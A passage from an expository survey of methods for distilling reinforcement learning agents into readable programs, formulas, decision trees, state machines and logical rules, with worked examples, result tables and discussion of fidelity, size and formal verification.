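| No sketch | No lap | No lap |
| Only the agent's own recordings | No lap | No lap |

"No lap" means that 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race. The sketch and the extra data from step 2 were both necessary. The conditions, which a reader would probably look at first, made almost no difference on the speedway.

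The program was slower than the network but steadier. On the speedway, the standard deviation of its steering was 0.13, compared with the network's 0.60. It finished on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. When the researchers blocked its two sensors half the time on the speedway, it drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21. Although these are good qualities in a driver, they make the program a worse explanation of the network, because the network lacks them. Someone who used the program to predict how the network would drive on a new track would be wrong.

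A simple search can be enough for a small task. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) combines imitation, DAgger-style data collection and step-by-step changes to a program. On a pendulum swing-up task, this method found short programs that performed almost as well as the policies they copied.

### Lifting and projecting

If no program closely matches a finished agent, projecting the agent onto a program just once loses much of its skill, as with small trees. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with PROPEL, which alternates between training a network and projecting the result onto a program.

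Each round starts from a program $\pi$. PROPEL adds a neural network $f$ to it, so that the combined policy takes the action

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the combination close to the program. This is the "lift" into a larger space of policies, where gradients exist. With the program held fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network to improve the return. PROPEL then projects $h$ back by searching for a program that imitates it, again with DAgger-style data collection. The new program starts the next round.

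The convergence theorem limits how much worse the programs are than the best program in the class. If $\Delta$ is their expected extra cost, averaged over $T$ rounds, then

$$\Delta \le C\left(\beta + \sigma\sqrt{\epsilon + 1/T}\right)$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ bounds the error of each projection, and $\sigma^2$ and $\beta$ bound the variance and bias of the estimated gradients. Errors do not accumulate across rounds, but running more rounds does not remove them.

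The theorem assumes that the cost is convex over the larger space, meaning that averaging the actions of two policies never gives a higher cost than the average of their two costs. Driving violates this assumption. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average hits it. The set of programs must also be convex. Verma and colleagues point out that allowing random mixtures of programs would make it convex, but a reader would then have to understand a mixture instead of a single program. The analysis also assumes that networks can approximate any policy in the larger space arbitrarily closely, which it needs to justify taking gradients only in the network. The theorem is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work for a race car.

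In the 2019 experiments, Verma and colleagues trained each method 25 times on five TORCS tracks. These are the median lap times on three of them, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets:

| Controller | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written starting program | 312.9 s (0%) | 244.2 s (0%) | 402.9 s (0%) |
| Neural agent | 78.8 s (24%) | 101.1 s (40%) | Crash (92%) |
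| Program, projected once | 108.3 s (24%) | 163.3 s (40%) | Crash (92%) |
| Program, PROPEL | 93.7 s (4%) | 147.3 s (12%) | 256.6 s (16%) |
| Tree, projected once (VIPER) | 83.6 s (24%) | 110.6 s (40%) | Crash (92%) |
| Tree, PROPEL | 78.3 s (4%) | 109.8 s (16%) | 236.0 s (36%) |

PROPEL's programs and trees drove faster and crashed less often than those from a single projection, partly because PROPEL started from a slow, hand-written controller that never crashed. The single projections copied neural agents that often crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from those neural agents instead, it failed on several tracks.

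Each PROPEL program was also tested on the four tracks where it had not trained. The median run finished in 10 of the 20 pairings of program and track, compared with two for the neural agents.

### Formulas for the action

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a set of data, choosing both the formula's structure and its constants. Most methods use genetic programming, which maintains a population of formulas, recombines and mutates them, and keeps the best for the next generation.

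A formula can also be the policy from the start. *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) trains a recurrent network to write formulas one symbol at a time. Each formula controls the agent without the network, and the reward it earns is used to update the network. According to Dutta and colleagues, this avoids the mismatch between imitating an agent and earning reward, but the network tends to settle too early on one kind of formula. Landajuela and colleagues introduced two techniques to make it explore more widely. Across eight benchmark tasks, their formulas had a better average rank and average score than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

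S-REINFORCE trains a network and fits formulas at the same time. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, trains the network for 2,000 episodes. Every tenth episode from episode 400, genetic programming fits formulas to the probabilities the network gave its actions in the latest run. For much of the training, the formulas also choose the actions in every tenth episode, and the network learns from the results after a correction for actions chosen by a different policy.

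On cart-pole, the best formula was

$$P(\text{right}) = 0.48 + 2\theta + 0.595\,\omega$$

where $\theta$ is the tilt of the pole to the right in radians and $\omega$ is the speed at which the tilt is growing. With the pole upright and still, the cart moves right with probability 0.48. With a tilt of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.68. The formula ignores the cart's position and speed, which would be hard to discover by inspecting a network.

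The formula can also produce invalid probabilities. At a tilt of 0.1 and a speed of 0.8, it gives a probability of 1.16 for moving right and −0.16 for moving left. Dutta and colleagues set a probability to 0.5 if the formula makes it negative. Taken literally, this rule makes the cart choose at random when it most needs to move right.

A readable formula can describe a poor agent. S-REINFORCE produced formulas for the lunar lander's thrusters, but the agent they describe had not learned to land. It averaged −275 after 2,000 episodes, hardly better than plain REINFORCE at −295, while the lander in the Voronoi experiments averaged 162.

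Formulas can also be harder to read than they need to be. In a task of designing molecules, the state was a list of 1,024 yes-or-no features, and S-REINFORCE found this formula for one of the 45 actions (written here with a repeated term combined):

$$\log P = s_{697} - s_{131} - s_{936} - 2\cos(s_{408}) - \cos(s_{621})$$

Every feature is 0 or 1, so each cosine is either 1 or 0.54, and the formula is only a weighted sum in disguise:

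$$\log P \approx s_{697} + 0.92\,s_{408} + 0.46\,s_{621} - s_{936} - s_{131} - 3$$

The second version is easier to follow, although the reader still needs a chemist to say what feature 697 is.

The search gets much harder when the input is an image. An operator such as plus or times combines two values, so a formula over thousands of pixels has to be enormous. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) therefore run an object detector first and build formulas from the features of the objects it finds. They also train a neural agent before they fit any formula, because genetic programming is slow if it has to explore the game at the same time.

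### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows how much a fitted formula depends on the states in the data. Suppose an agent has to keep a quantity $s$ at zero and takes the action $a = \tanh(2s)$. For small $s$, this is almost exactly $2s$. For large $s$, it levels off at 1, like a motor reaching its limit. Let the function class be the lines $a = ks$, and let the distance be the squared difference between the actions. The best $k$ is then

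$$k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,s \tanh(2s)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,s^2\,]}$$

If the visited states are spread evenly over the range from −1 to 1, the numerator is 0.409 and the denominator is 1/3, so $k$ is about 1.23. Narrower ranges give other answers:

| Visited states | $k$ | Action at $s = 0.1$ | Action at $s = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 1.23 | 0.12 | 1.23 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.17 | 1.69 |
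| −0.1 to 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| *The agent itself* | | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The agent is the same in every row, and each $k$ is correct for its own distribution of states. An agent that performs well stays close to zero, so fitting a formula to recordings of it gives $2s$. That formula is very accurate in ordinary operation but off by a factor of two after a large disturbance, when someone is most likely to consult the explanation. Fitting to the wide range reduces the error after large disturbances, but understates the small corrections that the agent makes nearly all the time.

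Allowing formulas that contain tanh would solve the problem in principle, because the candidates would then include the exact policy, $\tanh(2s)$. But for small $s$ this is nearly equal to $2s$: at $s = 0.1$ the values are 0.197 and 0.200. A search that favors short formulas, as most do, would choose $2s$ unless the data included some larger disturbances.

### State machines from recurrent agents

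Some agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next as memory. The agent's action depends on past observations through this vector, which nobody can read. A *Moore machine* is a simpler model with memory. It has a finite number of memory states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each current memory state and observation.

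In the corridor, a tree that tests only the cell number gets no reward. A Moore machine with the same input needs just two memory states to make every move correctly, even though it never observes the key. The first state outputs "left", the second outputs "right", and the machine switches from the first to the second when it observes cell 0.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from trained agents:

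1. They record the agent's memory vectors and its internal summaries of the observations.
2. For each of the two, they train a small network that squeezes a vector through a bottleneck and then reconstructs it. Each unit in the bottleneck rounds its value to −1, 0 or 1.
3. They insert both bottlenecks into the agent and, if its performance drops, retrain it to match the original action probabilities.
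4. They run the modified agent and list every code that appears, along with the transitions between codes.
5. A standard algorithm merges memory states that are interchangeable.

A bottleneck with 64 units has $3^{64}$ possible codes, but an agent uses very few of them. In Pong, merging reduced one agent's 373 memory states to three, with ten kinds of observation, and it still won every round. On small artificial tasks where the correct machine was known in advance, the method recovered it in 11 of 12 settings.

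The Pong machine's next memory state depends only on the current observation, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't use its memory. The Bowling machine has only one kind of observation, so the agent ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions. In Freeway, the agent always goes up.

Rounding can also lose rare but important behaviour. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to at most 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the extracted machine never pressed it.

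Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, later found the merged machines hard to interpret, because merging puts screens that a person would see as unrelated into one state. They kept the larger machines and shortened only the stretches without a choice, leaving the *decision points*, where the next step depends on the observation. They then removed branches one by one and checked whether the score dropped.

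A Pong agent had one decision point, which it reached once per round. There it chose among three routines based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. It still won every round when it had only one of the routines available. All seven Atari agents in the study could likewise play a fixed sequence of moves with no loss of score.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that the Pong agent reacts to the screen and ignores its memory, because the games were deterministic. A given screen indicates how far the game has progressed, so reacting to screens produces the same moves as following a script. Only a game with some randomness could distinguish the two descriptions, just as only a large disturbance could distinguish $2s$ from $\tanh(2s)$. Pruning shows only that the agent didn't need the screen, so the original agent may still have used it.

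On tasks with random starting positions, actions depended on observations. The pruned cart-pole machine had two decision points and switched from moving left to moving right when the pole's speed crossed a threshold. For the lunar lander, one pruned machine had 184 decision points and another had 230. For randomized versions of the Atari games, the machines consisted mostly of states that never recurred from one episode to the next, and Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether the method or the agents caused this.

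State machines are also useful for formal verification. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same kind of bottleneck to turn a recurrent policy into a finite controller that can be checked. With three bottleneck units, the controller has at most 27 memory states.

### Trees as programs that people can edit

Understanding how an agent makes decisions is often a first step towards correcting it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that fits a decision tree to a trained agent and rewrites the tree as a Python program of nested if-else statements.

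INTERPRETER's trees can test the difference between two features as well as single features. In Pong, one test can compare the height of the paddle with the height of the ball, where an ordinary tree would need a series of tests to approximate the comparison. The number of possible tests grows with the square of the number of features, so INTERPRETER first discards features that never change. In the submarine game Seaquest, this reduces 172 features to 54.

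With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original agents on six of eight Atari games. Ordinary trees did far worse, even with many nodes. INTERPRETER failed on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The experiments also cast some doubt on VIPER's weighting of states. In the standard version of Pong, trees of equal size did about equally well with and without the weighting, but Bastani and colleagues had found a difference in their own version of the game.

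Kohler and colleagues then edited the programs by hand. The manual for Seaquest tells players to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for collecting one, and the agent rarely brought any to the surface. Adding one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver raised the share of games with a rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's height. Replacing it with the ball's height changed nothing in the normal game and prevented a drop in performance when the opponent stood still after each shot.

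Both edits improve the program and leave the network as it was, so they help only if the program replaces the network.

A program can copy every action and still obscure the reason for it. Kohler and colleagues applied INTERPRETER to a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 after 39, 45 and 80 days. The resulting program matched the rule perfectly, but its tests subtract days since planting, or grain weight, from nitrogen. These differences do not make sense to a reader, unlike the difference between two heights. Only the first of the three dates is recognisable, in a threshold of −39.5.

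### Projection after training and during training

The PIRL search, INTERPRETER and the extraction of state machines start from a finished agent, whereas PROPEL projects throughout training and discards the network at the end. PROPEL's final program is itself the agent, so its fidelity to a network no longer matters. S-REINFORCE produces both a network and a formula, and the formula's fidelity matters only if the user deploys the network.

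Some methods use no neural agent. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves short ordered lists of rules by testing them in the environment. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the action, and the user sets the number of rules in advance. Its reported results on three standard control tasks are comparable to those of deep reinforcement learning.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that imitating a trained network tends to produce larger policies than direct training does, but that direct training can be unstable, lack a firm theoretical basis or depend on built-in assumptions about the solution.

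In the tanh example, fitting the line after training makes $k$ an estimate that changes with the states in the recording. If PROPEL used the same class of lines, a network would bend the line in each round, perhaps so that it levels off for large $s$, and the projection would then straighten it again. The projection would discard any improvement that a line cannot express and keep the rest as a better $k$. The states in the data would come from the policies in training, so they would include any disturbances those policies failed to prevent. The final line might control the system worse than $\tanh(2s)$, but its $k$ would be exactly the number that the agent uses.

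## How simple a fitted model can be and still describe the agent

A larger tree or a longer program can copy an agent more closely, but it takes a person longer to read. How much worse a smaller model does depends on whether one measures fidelity or return, and several of the main experiments on size report only return.

### Measuring readability without readers

Testing how well people understand policies takes time and money, so researchers usually rely on a count instead, most often the number of nodes in a tree. Node counts can't be used to compare a tree with a formula. They can also mislead when comparing trees, because someone looking up a single action reads only one path. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them.

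Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measures that work for any kind of policy. The time a computer needs to produce one action stands for the effort of working out a single decision by hand. The policy's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that spells out every calculation in sequence. One unfolded policy for Mountain Car gives each action a score, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity:

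$$\begin{aligned} \text{left:} &\quad 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575 \\ \text{no push:} &\quad -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630 \\ \text{right:} &\quad -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 \end{aligned}$$

The policy takes the action with the highest score. For a car at rest at $x = -0.5$, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. If the car is rolling left at a speed of 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader needs six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons to find one action. Before unfolding, the policy is a single call to a library function, which hides these operations, and policies of the same class got almost the same measurements whatever their size.

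Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 policies to existing neural agents using DAgger, VIPER's weighted version of it, and plain imitation of recordings. The policies came in 15 classes from four families: linear policies, ordinary trees, "oblique" trees that test weighted sums of features, and small neural networks. The tasks were simple control problems, simulated robots, and Atari games with object positions as input. The two measures broadly match earlier user studies on which classes people find easier. But neither measure accounts for whether the features mean anything to a reader, so a test on the distance to the nearest obstacle counts the same as a test on one pixel.

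### Where simplicity is cheap

On the simple control problems, the fitted policies almost always matched the agents they copied. In lunar lander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward. Some fairly readable policies also solved Pong and half-cheetah, meaning they reached a fixed score. But no policy solved Seaquest, and on average the policies for robots and Atari games did worse than the original agents. Small networks did best on the control problems, and trees did best on the Atari games.

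These results concern only reward, so they leave open whether a readable half-cheetah policy runs with the same gait as the agent it copies.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured both fidelity and return in *ReShap*. For one lunar lander agent, a decision tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states and earned 46% of its return. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of features, matched the agent in only 73% of states but earned 198% of its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one, but a model that performs well doesn't help someone investigating why an agent performs poorly.

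High fidelity to the agent can be uninformative. One agent for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games, so every fitted model matched it trivially.

### Pruning a large tree

One way to look for the smallest adequate tree is to start with a large one and cut. Ringer and Tokic, in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to ten trained agents and compared three pruning rules:

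- Cut every branch below a chosen depth.
- Turn a node into a leaf once its examples are nearly uniform. The measure is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of examples with action $k$.
- Run the tree, count how often it visits each node, and remove the least visited nodes in batches. Then run it again, and reject the cut if the return has fallen too far. A rejected batch is split in half and each half tried separately.

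After each cut, a clean-up step merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which changes nothing in the tree's behaviour. The third rule did best in most environments. On cart-pole, it reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. These are some of its steps on the version of lunar lander with continuous thrust, where the original agent scored 262:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the agent's return |
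| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

The 32-leaf tree has 97% fewer leaves than the first tree and scores 13% lower. The dip in the middle is harder to interpret because the reported spread around these averages is 90 to 160 points, so some of the variation is probably noise. Choosing the best row afterwards would overstate how well the method works.

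For harder tasks, even the tree with 1,024 leaves was too small. It scored 5,023 on half-cheetah, compared with the agent's 8,898, and earned less than half the agent's return on a two-legged walker. On the standard lunar lander, however, the tree scored 233 and the agent 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the agent was overfitted and that simplification helped.

Pruning a tree based on the return it earns can remove branches that correctly describe the agent. If the tree has copied a harmful habit from the agent, removing that branch raises the return, so the cut will always pass a test based on return. Rarely visited branches are the first candidates for removal, but they describe what the agent does in unusual situations.

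Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, offer a stricter way to trade performance for size. Their tool needs a complete model of the environment, from which it computes an optimal controller. It then looks for a small tree whose value from the starting state, $V^{T}(s_0)$, satisfies

$$|V^{T}(s_0) - V(s_0)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $V(s_0)$ is the best possible value and the user chooses $\varepsilon$. The tool checks the finished tree against the model, so the limit is guaranteed.

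In one example, a robot on a hillside grid has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the optimal result, such as those in states the robot never reaches, cuts it to 21. If the chance of success may fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the border, and down. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, nearly half of the benchmark problems need only a single node, which means taking the same action wherever it is available. A single-node tree shows that the choice of action hardly matters in that problem, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about the original controller, which may have chosen many different actions.

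### Matching the decisions that matter

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) kept the size of the model fixed and changed the loss. The agent controls a simulated offshore wind farm, using real Belgian data. The farm sells its power in advance and pays or earns money when its output differs from the schedule. Each minute, the agent decides how far to depart from the schedule.

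The fitted model is an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a curve for each single feature and a heat map for each chosen pair of features. A reader can plot every term. For each recorded decision, the loss is the squared difference between the agent's action $a$ and the model's action $\hat a$, times a weight $w$:

$$\text{loss} = w\,(a - \hat a)^2$$

Fitting minimises the average of this loss. Ordinary action matching sets every weight to 1. In the value-oriented version, the weight grows with how much more profit the agent made than a simple controller that reacts to price thresholds.

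The table shows the average cost in euros per megawatt of capacity for each quarter of an hour. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the agent's actions the model reproduces.

| Controller | $R^2$ | Cost | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | – | 3.22 | – |
| Price thresholds | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree of depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Boosting machine, 15 terms | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
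| Boosting machine, 7 terms | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same 7 terms, value-oriented | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
| Original agent | – | 0.21 | 93% |

The value-oriented loss lowers the cost by 8% with no change in fit, presumably because the remaining errors occur where they do less harm. But this gain of 0.05 is small next to the 0.27 lost by reducing the model from 15 terms to 7. The loss also gives more weight to periods when the agent did well, which is nearly the opposite of what someone looking for the agent's mistakes would want.

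Bruninx and colleagues used expert knowledge to choose the seven terms, so that an operator could justify every effect. In the full model, a surplus built up earlier in the quarter-hour made the controller raise its output further. Since forecast errors can cause such a surplus, the controller would sometimes continue in the direction of the error regardless of what the grid needed. They replaced this term, which makes the controller easier to defend, but if the term reflected how the agent behaves, the shorter model no longer shows that behavior.

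The readable model revealed another oddity in the agent's policy. Both the model and the agent cut output especially sharply when the estimated price is between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, more than at even lower prices. Bruninx and colleagues checked the data and found that prices estimated to be in this range were more likely to end up negative, which plausibly explains the sharper cut.

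### A tree with 1,800 tests

By contrast, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used deep trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Five simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets. One tree per drone copies the neural policy. Fidelity is 91.2% at depth 10 and 97.9% at depth 15, where the tree has about 1,800 tests. Depth 20 more than doubles the number of tests but adds only 0.4 percentage points. The features matter more than the last levels of depth. With raw observations instead of hand-made features, a tree of depth 15 reaches only 78.2% fidelity.

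Such a tree can explain a single decision, which takes at most 15 tests and can be followed by hand. *SPOT* calls a size-limited tree simulatable in this sense. The tree doesn't explain what the drone will generally do, because nobody can hold all 1,800 tests in mind. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) calls even a cruise-control tree of 987 nodes "still too large to be explained". Farooq and Iqbal don't expect anyone to read the whole tree. They suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves, and they leave the rest to a machine.

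The machine is PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model with random transitions. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into such a model and tested 18 properties, of which 16 held, including all five on safety. The failures were capturing all three targets within 200 steps and dividing up roles among the drones. For comparison, they also estimated some of the probabilities for the original networks from 10,000 simulated episodes:

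| Property | Required | Trees | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the area | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping a safe distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

These figures are weaker than proofs, even for the trees. To keep the calculation manageable, PRISM examines two drones at a time and replaces the others with statistical models estimated from sample runs. Farooq and Iqbal estimate the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, the total error could reach 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit on collision risk, although they write that the risk would still be well below the limit.

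### Does a proof about the tree hold for the agent?

A proof about the fitted tree also holds for the agent if the two agree in every state the proof covers. The defective agent in the corridor would run at the locked door if it were in cell 4 without the key. The tree fitted to its recordings is "right with the key, left without it", and its fidelity on the recorded states is 100%. This tree provably reaches cell 5 from any of the nine states in at most nine moves, but the agent would stay in cell 4 forever if it started there without the key. The narrower claim that the tree reaches cell 5 from cell 2 in seven moves is also true of the agent, because the two agree in all seven states along the way.

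So a proof transfers if the agent and the tree agree in every state that the tree can reach from the starting states in question. With 97.9% fidelity, they don't. Farooq and Iqbal derive a limit for this case. If the tree causes a bad event with probability $\hat p$ and disagrees with the agent in a share $\epsilon$ of states, then over $H$ steps the agent's probability is at most

$$p \le \hat p + H\epsilon$$

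The agent and the fitted model pass through the same states until their first disagreement, and the chance of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\epsilon$. After a disagreement, the formula uses the worst possible outcome. With $\epsilon = 0.021$ and $H = 200$, the limit is 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For the formula to guarantee a collision risk below 1%, $\epsilon$ would have to be at most 0.0035%, or about one disagreement in 28,600 decisions, which is more decisions than the 20,000 in the test set.

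Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the limit is useless here and rely on the simulations instead, where the networks' safety figures differ from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points. That is good evidence about the networks, but running them for 10,000 episodes already gives a collision rate of about 0.2%, so the calculation on the trees adds little to that estimate.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a soft decision tree that computes exactly the same actions. Checking the tree was 21 times faster than checking the network in Mountain Car and twice as fast in cart-pole. But the tree can be as hard to read as the network, because it has to reproduce the policy exactly and so cannot simplify it.

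In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) let the simpler model differ from the original controller and measure by how much. Existing tools can't verify their original controllers, which steer from camera images, so they fit small networks that use position and speed instead. They calculate where the small networks can take the system and widen the result by a safety margin. To find the margin, one could run both controllers from 99 random starts and record the largest gap between their paths each time. The 95th smallest of these gaps will be at least as large as the gap from a new random start with a probability of at least 95%. The widened result applies to the original controller, but it allows failures from some starts.

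A safety proof can also work without a simpler model fitted to the agent. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts with an envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. For a car following another, it might allow any acceleration that leaves enough room to brake. Once there is a proof that every controller inside the envelope is safe, one only needs to verify that the network stays inside it.

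That last step means checking the network itself. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe tools that can do this for single decisions. Such a tool can show, for example, that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, for any sensor noise within given limits. This kind of check is NP-hard, so the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Marzari et al. also warn that a policy may pass at every step and still fail because small errors build up. An envelope avoids this failure because its proof covers the whole run.

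### Using the tree in place of the agent

If the tree replaces the original agent as the controller, a proof about the tree does not have to carry over to that agent, but it still requires a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree never loses a toy version of Pong, but they could not prove this for Atari Pong because the game's dynamics were unavailable.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees by tracking regions of states. It begins with a box that contains every possible starting state and cuts it along the tree's tests, so that the tree assigns a single action to each piece. It then moves each piece forward by one step and cuts again. If no piece leaves the safe region within 200 steps, the tree is safe for that long.

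They applied this to 21 trees fitted with VIPER for cart-pole, and none passed. For 20 of the trees, they found actual episodes in which the pole fell or the cart left its track. One tree with a nearly perfect average return failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss its failures. These results are compatible with the proof Bastani and colleagues gave for cart-pole, which covers only ten steps, because the failures come later.

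König and colleagues also use the failures to improve trees, tracing each failure back to earlier states and training the tree further from there. In a continuous version of Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree proved to reach the goal from every start. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. The trees in these experiments had learned directly from reward, not by copying an agent.

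A machine can therefore check trees that are too large for a person, but size is a problem for the machine too, because more leaves cut the regions into more pieces. On cart-pole, 40 of the 48 runs ran out of memory with trees of depth only 7.

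## Learning logical rules from an agent's recorded behaviour

A test in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature of the state with a fixed number. Logical rules can instead refer to objects and the relations between them, so one rule may cover states whose feature values all differ. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a family of methods for learning such rules from examples.

### Atoms, rules and entailment

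An *atom* is a predicate applied to particular things. In the corridor, holding(key) is true once the agent has the key, and toward(door, right) is true if stepping right brings the agent closer to the door. An atom can also contain a *variable*, which by convention starts with a capital letter. In toward(door, D), D stands for any direction that leads to the door.

A rule has a *head*, which is its conclusion, and a *body*, which is its list of conditions:

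$$\text{move}(D) \leftarrow \text{holding(key)},\ \text{toward(door}, D)$$

An example of a logical rule is "if the agent holds the key and direction D leads to the door, the agent moves in direction D", where D is a variable. Rules with variables are called *first-order*, and rules without them are called *propositional*.

*Background knowledge* is everything the learner receives in advance. Here it includes the door's position, the key's starting cell, and a definition of "toward" in terms of positions. A set of premises *entails* a conclusion if the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. If the agent is in cell 3 with the key, the background knowledge entails toward(door, right). Together with the rule above, it also entails move(right).

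Each recorded decision gives a *positive example*, the move the agent made, and a *negative example* for every move it could have made but didn't. The rules must entail the positive examples but not the negative ones.

### A search by hand

The agent makes seven decisions in an episode, which give seven positive and seven negative examples. Suppose the learner may use four conditions: holding(key), its negation, toward(key, D) and toward(door, D). The condition toward(key, D) refers to the cell where the key lay at the start, even after the agent has picked it up.

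FOIL, a rule learner from 1990, builds one rule at a time. It starts with an empty body, which permits every move, and adds the condition that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones:

| Body | Positive examples covered | Negative examples covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 7 | 7 |
| holding(key) | 5 | 5 |
| not holding(key) | 2 | 2 |
| toward(key, D) | 2 | 4 |
| toward(door, D) | 5 | 2 |

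The best first condition is toward(door, D). It still covers two negative examples, because the agent walked away from the door in cells 2 and 1 when it had no key. Adding holding(key) removes both and keeps all five positive examples, so the first rule is complete.

The learner then sets aside the five examples that this rule explains and starts again with the other two. The condition "not holding(key)" covers both, along with two negative examples, and adding toward(key, D) removes the negative ones. The result is

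$$\begin{aligned} \text{move}(D) &\leftarrow \text{holding(key)},\ \text{toward(door}, D) \\ \text{move}(D) &\leftarrow \text{not holding(key)},\ \text{toward(key}, D) \end{aligned}$$

The agent moves toward the key if it is not holding it, and otherwise toward the door.

There are only 11 possible bodies with four conditions and at most two per rule, but about 79 million with 100 conditions and at most five per rule. A greedy search like this one examines only a few of them, but it can miss conditions that are useful only in combination. *Scaling up Heuristic Planning with Relational Decision Trees* (2014) describes the usual way to restrict the search in advance, a *language bias*, which specifies the predicates that may appear and the types of their arguments.

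### The mirrored corridor

In a reversed corridor, the key is in cell 5, the locked door is between cells 1 and 0, and the agent starts in cell 3 and is rewarded for entering cell 0. Under the two rules, the agent moves right twice to reach the key, then left five times, passing through the door to cell 0. The return is 0.53, as before. The decision tree fitted to the original corridor, "right with the key, left without it", sends the agent left from cell 3 to the locked door, where it pushes forever.

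The recordings alone give no reason to prefer the rules to the tree, because "right" and "toward the door" are the same direction in every state of the original corridor. If the vocabulary had included the condition "D is right", that condition would have covered five positive and two negative examples, the same as toward(door, D), and the learner would have had to choose between them arbitrarily. The rules work in the mirrored corridor because a person excluded "left" and "right" from the vocabulary.

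It is also unclear whether the agent would succeed there. A network trained only in the original corridor might have learned to go left until it has the key. The tree would then correctly predict the agent's failure, and the rules would not.

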